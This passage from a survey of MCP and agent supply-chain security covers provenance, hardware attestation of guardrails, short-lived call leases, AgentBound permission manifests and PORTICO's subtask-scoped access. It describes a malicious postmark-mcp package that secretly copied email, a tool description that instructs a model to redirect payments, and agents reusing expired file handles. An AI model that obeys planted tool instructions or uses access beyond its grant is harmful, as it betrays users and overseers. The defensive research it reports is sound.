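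A team that used provenance to accept only packages built from Postmark's own repository would have rejected the `postmark-mcp` copy. Provenance would not have helped a team that had accepted the copy's developer as the publisher, because the malicious version 1.0.16 could have had a record just as genuine as one for the harmless version before it.

These records also don't fully cover what happens between the build and the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that neither Sigstore nor SLSA shows which registry delivered a package. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating build provenance as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

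*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) adapts SLSA's graded levels to agent skills. The lowest level requires basic provenance, which shows where a skill came from. Higher levels also require evidence of what the skill does, and the highest requires formal verification, a mathematical proof about its behaviour.

### Which code is running

Provenance describes a package, but a remote server's operator could publish one package and run another. Hardware-backed attestation addresses this problem using a *trusted execution environment*, an area in which the processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine. According to *AI Identity* (2026), this environment protects the program even from the hardware's owner.

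When the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it, called a *measurement*, and later signs a document containing this measurement. A user who has the program's source code can work out the expected measurement and compare the two.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied this to OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud so that users could check that an agent's reply had passed through a particular *guardrail*, a program that screens an agent's inputs, actions or replies. The developer publishes the code of the guardrail and of a wrapper program around it, but keeps the agent private. The hardware measures the wrapper and guardrail when they start, and the wrapper then loads the agent. Each reply can come with a signed document containing the measurement and a hash of the request and reply.

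The researchers changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. The user's check detected every change. Running the guardrail and generating replies took 25 to 38 per cent longer on the rented machine than on an ordinary one. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a typical one for such an agent.

The measurement does not include the agent, so a developer could give the agent a new tool without changing the measurement users receive. If that tool could run commands inside the protected area, the agent might be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts and other text that can't run as code.

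The guardrail can also be wrong. In one of their tests, a content filter caught only 54 per cent of unsafe material. They warn developers not to claim safety when they have only proved that a guardrail ran.

### When a known program loads something new

Even a measurement of the whole agent program describes it only as it was when it started. The program may then read a list of servers from a configuration file, fetch new tool definitions or download more code. The measurement won't reflect these changes unless the system also measures what the program loads later. *MCP-38* describes servers that load their main functions from an outside address while they run, so the operator can change what they do without updating the package.

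Cloud customers may not be able to check even the initial program. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, from the processor alone up to the applications. It reports that customers often receive evidence about the hardware and how the system started, but little or none about the code that then runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that if the code is private, the hardware can still prove that a particular program ran, but users can't judge whether to trust the program because they don't know what it contains.

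Some researchers try to cover what happens later. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that attests the protected virtual machine and the graphics processor, enforces policies on what agents may do, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, which is designed for agents on large scientific computers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job, rather than relying only on the identity of the agent's code.

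A remote server can also change between the check and the call. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to update a support ticket. By the time the call arrives, the provider may have gone back to a vulnerable release or routed the request through another service. The agent's login remains valid in both cases.

In one design, a verifier checks the server program shortly before a risky call. The agent then receives a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one caller, one server program and one operation, with limits on the parameters. Just before the tool runs, a gate in front of it checks the lease and how old the verifier's result is.

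| Oldest check the gate accepts | Changes between check and call that it blocked |
|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 100% |
| 500 milliseconds | 60% |
| 5 seconds | 0% |

These figures depend on when Ding and colleagues staged the changes, so they aren't general safety margins. But they show why a single check at connection time gives little assurance about a call made an hour later. With the full design, the slowest 5 per cent of normal calls took at least 15.3 milliseconds, compared with 12.2 milliseconds with an ordinary login check alone. The researchers ran these tests locally with simulated attestation, so real hardware would add to the delay.

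The lease resembles Kim and Kang's formation-consistent dispatch, which also checks a call just before it takes effect. Both depend on a gate that every call must pass through. In *ACLE-MCP*, the provider controls that gate, so a customer must trust the provider not to let calls bypass it.

### Limits on what the code can do

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that organisations need attestation of an agent's capabilities, as well as knowing that it runs on verified hardware. A signed list of capabilities would still be only a claim, like MCP's behaviour hints, unless something stopped the program from using capabilities that weren't on it.

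In *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), each MCP server comes with a *manifest*, modelled on Android app permissions, that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks all other access. This requires no changes to the server's code.

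The container installs the server's package at launch, before it restricts the network. It could therefore install a new release that no one has reviewed, but once running, that release would be under the same limits as the old one.

Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers. About 83 per cent of the servers needed network access and 74 per cent needed to read files. These broad categories therefore do little to distinguish risky servers from safe ones, and the choice of folders and addresses matters more.

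They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and report that 80.9 per cent were accurate. That figure appears to rest on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable, because 74 per cent of the developers didn't reply and a few were still discussing the manifest. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 28 of the generated manifests matched these exactly. Most of the differences were permissions that the generated manifest had left out. A missing permission is more likely to stop a server from working than to give it too much access.

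In tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections and one that its developers wrote to steal login keys, AgentBound blocked every attack that tried to go beyond the permitted files, commands or addresses. For instance, it stopped a maps server from sending requests to an address other than Google's. It added a few tenths of a second to a server's startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to ordinary operations.

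AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. One server's tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect payments made with a different, legitimate server, and neither server needed extra access. AgentBound would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp` either, because it sent its hidden copies through the email service it was supposed to use. By contrast, a container that exposed only the project's folder would have limited the effect of the flaw in `git_add`, which let an agent stage files from elsewhere on the machine.

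### Permissions that end with a subtask

A fixed limit has to allow everything the agent may need during a task, including access it needs for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes withdrawing such access when the agent no longer needs it. The paper's system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent's model and its tools and follows a *task contract*. This is a written list of what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, and what is forbidden.

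Suppose an agent has to add a timeout setting to two files. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second, PORTICO checks that the contract allows this and gives the model temporary *handles*, references it needs to read or edit the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles. The file's name may still be in the model's context, but the model can no longer open the file without a new grant. The model can't extend its access by claiming that the work is unfinished, because PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself.

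Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. In ten runs of each, the agent tried to use a file again after the relevant subtask had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, the agent tried to write to a file with an old handle. PORTICO allowed none of these writes, and the other version allowed all six. These results follow almost directly from the design. They confirm that withdrawal works, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse access they no longer need.

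Agents left more tasks unfinished with PORTICO. In 185 runs of coding tasks, many of which needed additional files or tools, agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. When PORTICO granted no additional access, they completed only 21 per cent. In a supplementary test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when it didn't withdraw access. Some contracts ended access too early, and some models didn't request it again.

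PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in the main tests, but the same contracts both set its rules and defined what counted as forbidden. If a contract permits an action it shouldn't, PORTICO will allow that action. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long people take to write and review these contracts. PORTICO also controls only the calls that pass through it, so it doesn't cover a command that reaches the shell or network by another route.

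### What is in use

The official MCP registry's checks on names give some evidence of who published a server, but the registry doesn't hold tool definitions, so it can't show whether a definition is the approved one. In March 2026, *MCP-38* listed as a weakness of the protocol that it has no built-in way to check that a tool hasn't changed since approval. None of the proposals in the table reports having been adopted into the MCP specification.

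| System | What it establishes or enforces | Status reported by its developers |
|---|---|---|
| AttestMCP | The server's identity and its broad features | Prototype added to a client |
| ETDI | The publisher signed this version of the definition | Prototype in a modified MCP kit |
| Metere's attested admission | A trusted key vouches for the server, and only listed tools run | Ships in Enclawed's product |
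| Proof-of-Guardrail | A published program screened the reply | Prototype on a commercial cloud |
| ACLE-MCP | The expected program is about to handle the call | Prototype with mostly simulated attestation |
| AgentBound | The server stays within permitted files and addresses | Research prototype |
| PORTICO | Temporary access ends with the subtask | Research prototype |

Developers can already sign packages with Sigstore, GitHub offers signed build records, and cloud companies rent machines with hardware attestation. An organisation can therefore require signed packages, run local servers in containers and keep closed tool lists without waiting for MCP to change. But it can't yet expect outside servers to prove which tools and code they are running.

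Metere attributes the lack of statements from public servers to the absence of a common format. A publisher has little reason to sign a document that almost no client reads, and a client that refused unsigned servers would lose most of its tools. Maloyan and Namiot expect the same difficulty with AttestMCP, which by default accepts unsigned servers with a warning during the changeover. They warn that if most servers stay unsigned, users will keep that setting and lose the benefit.

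It is unclear how close Metere's format is to becoming a standard. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (June 2026) states in its limitations section that he had not yet submitted the format to MCP's maintainers, but its acknowledgements cite a companion proposal, number 2809, in the MCP project's repository.
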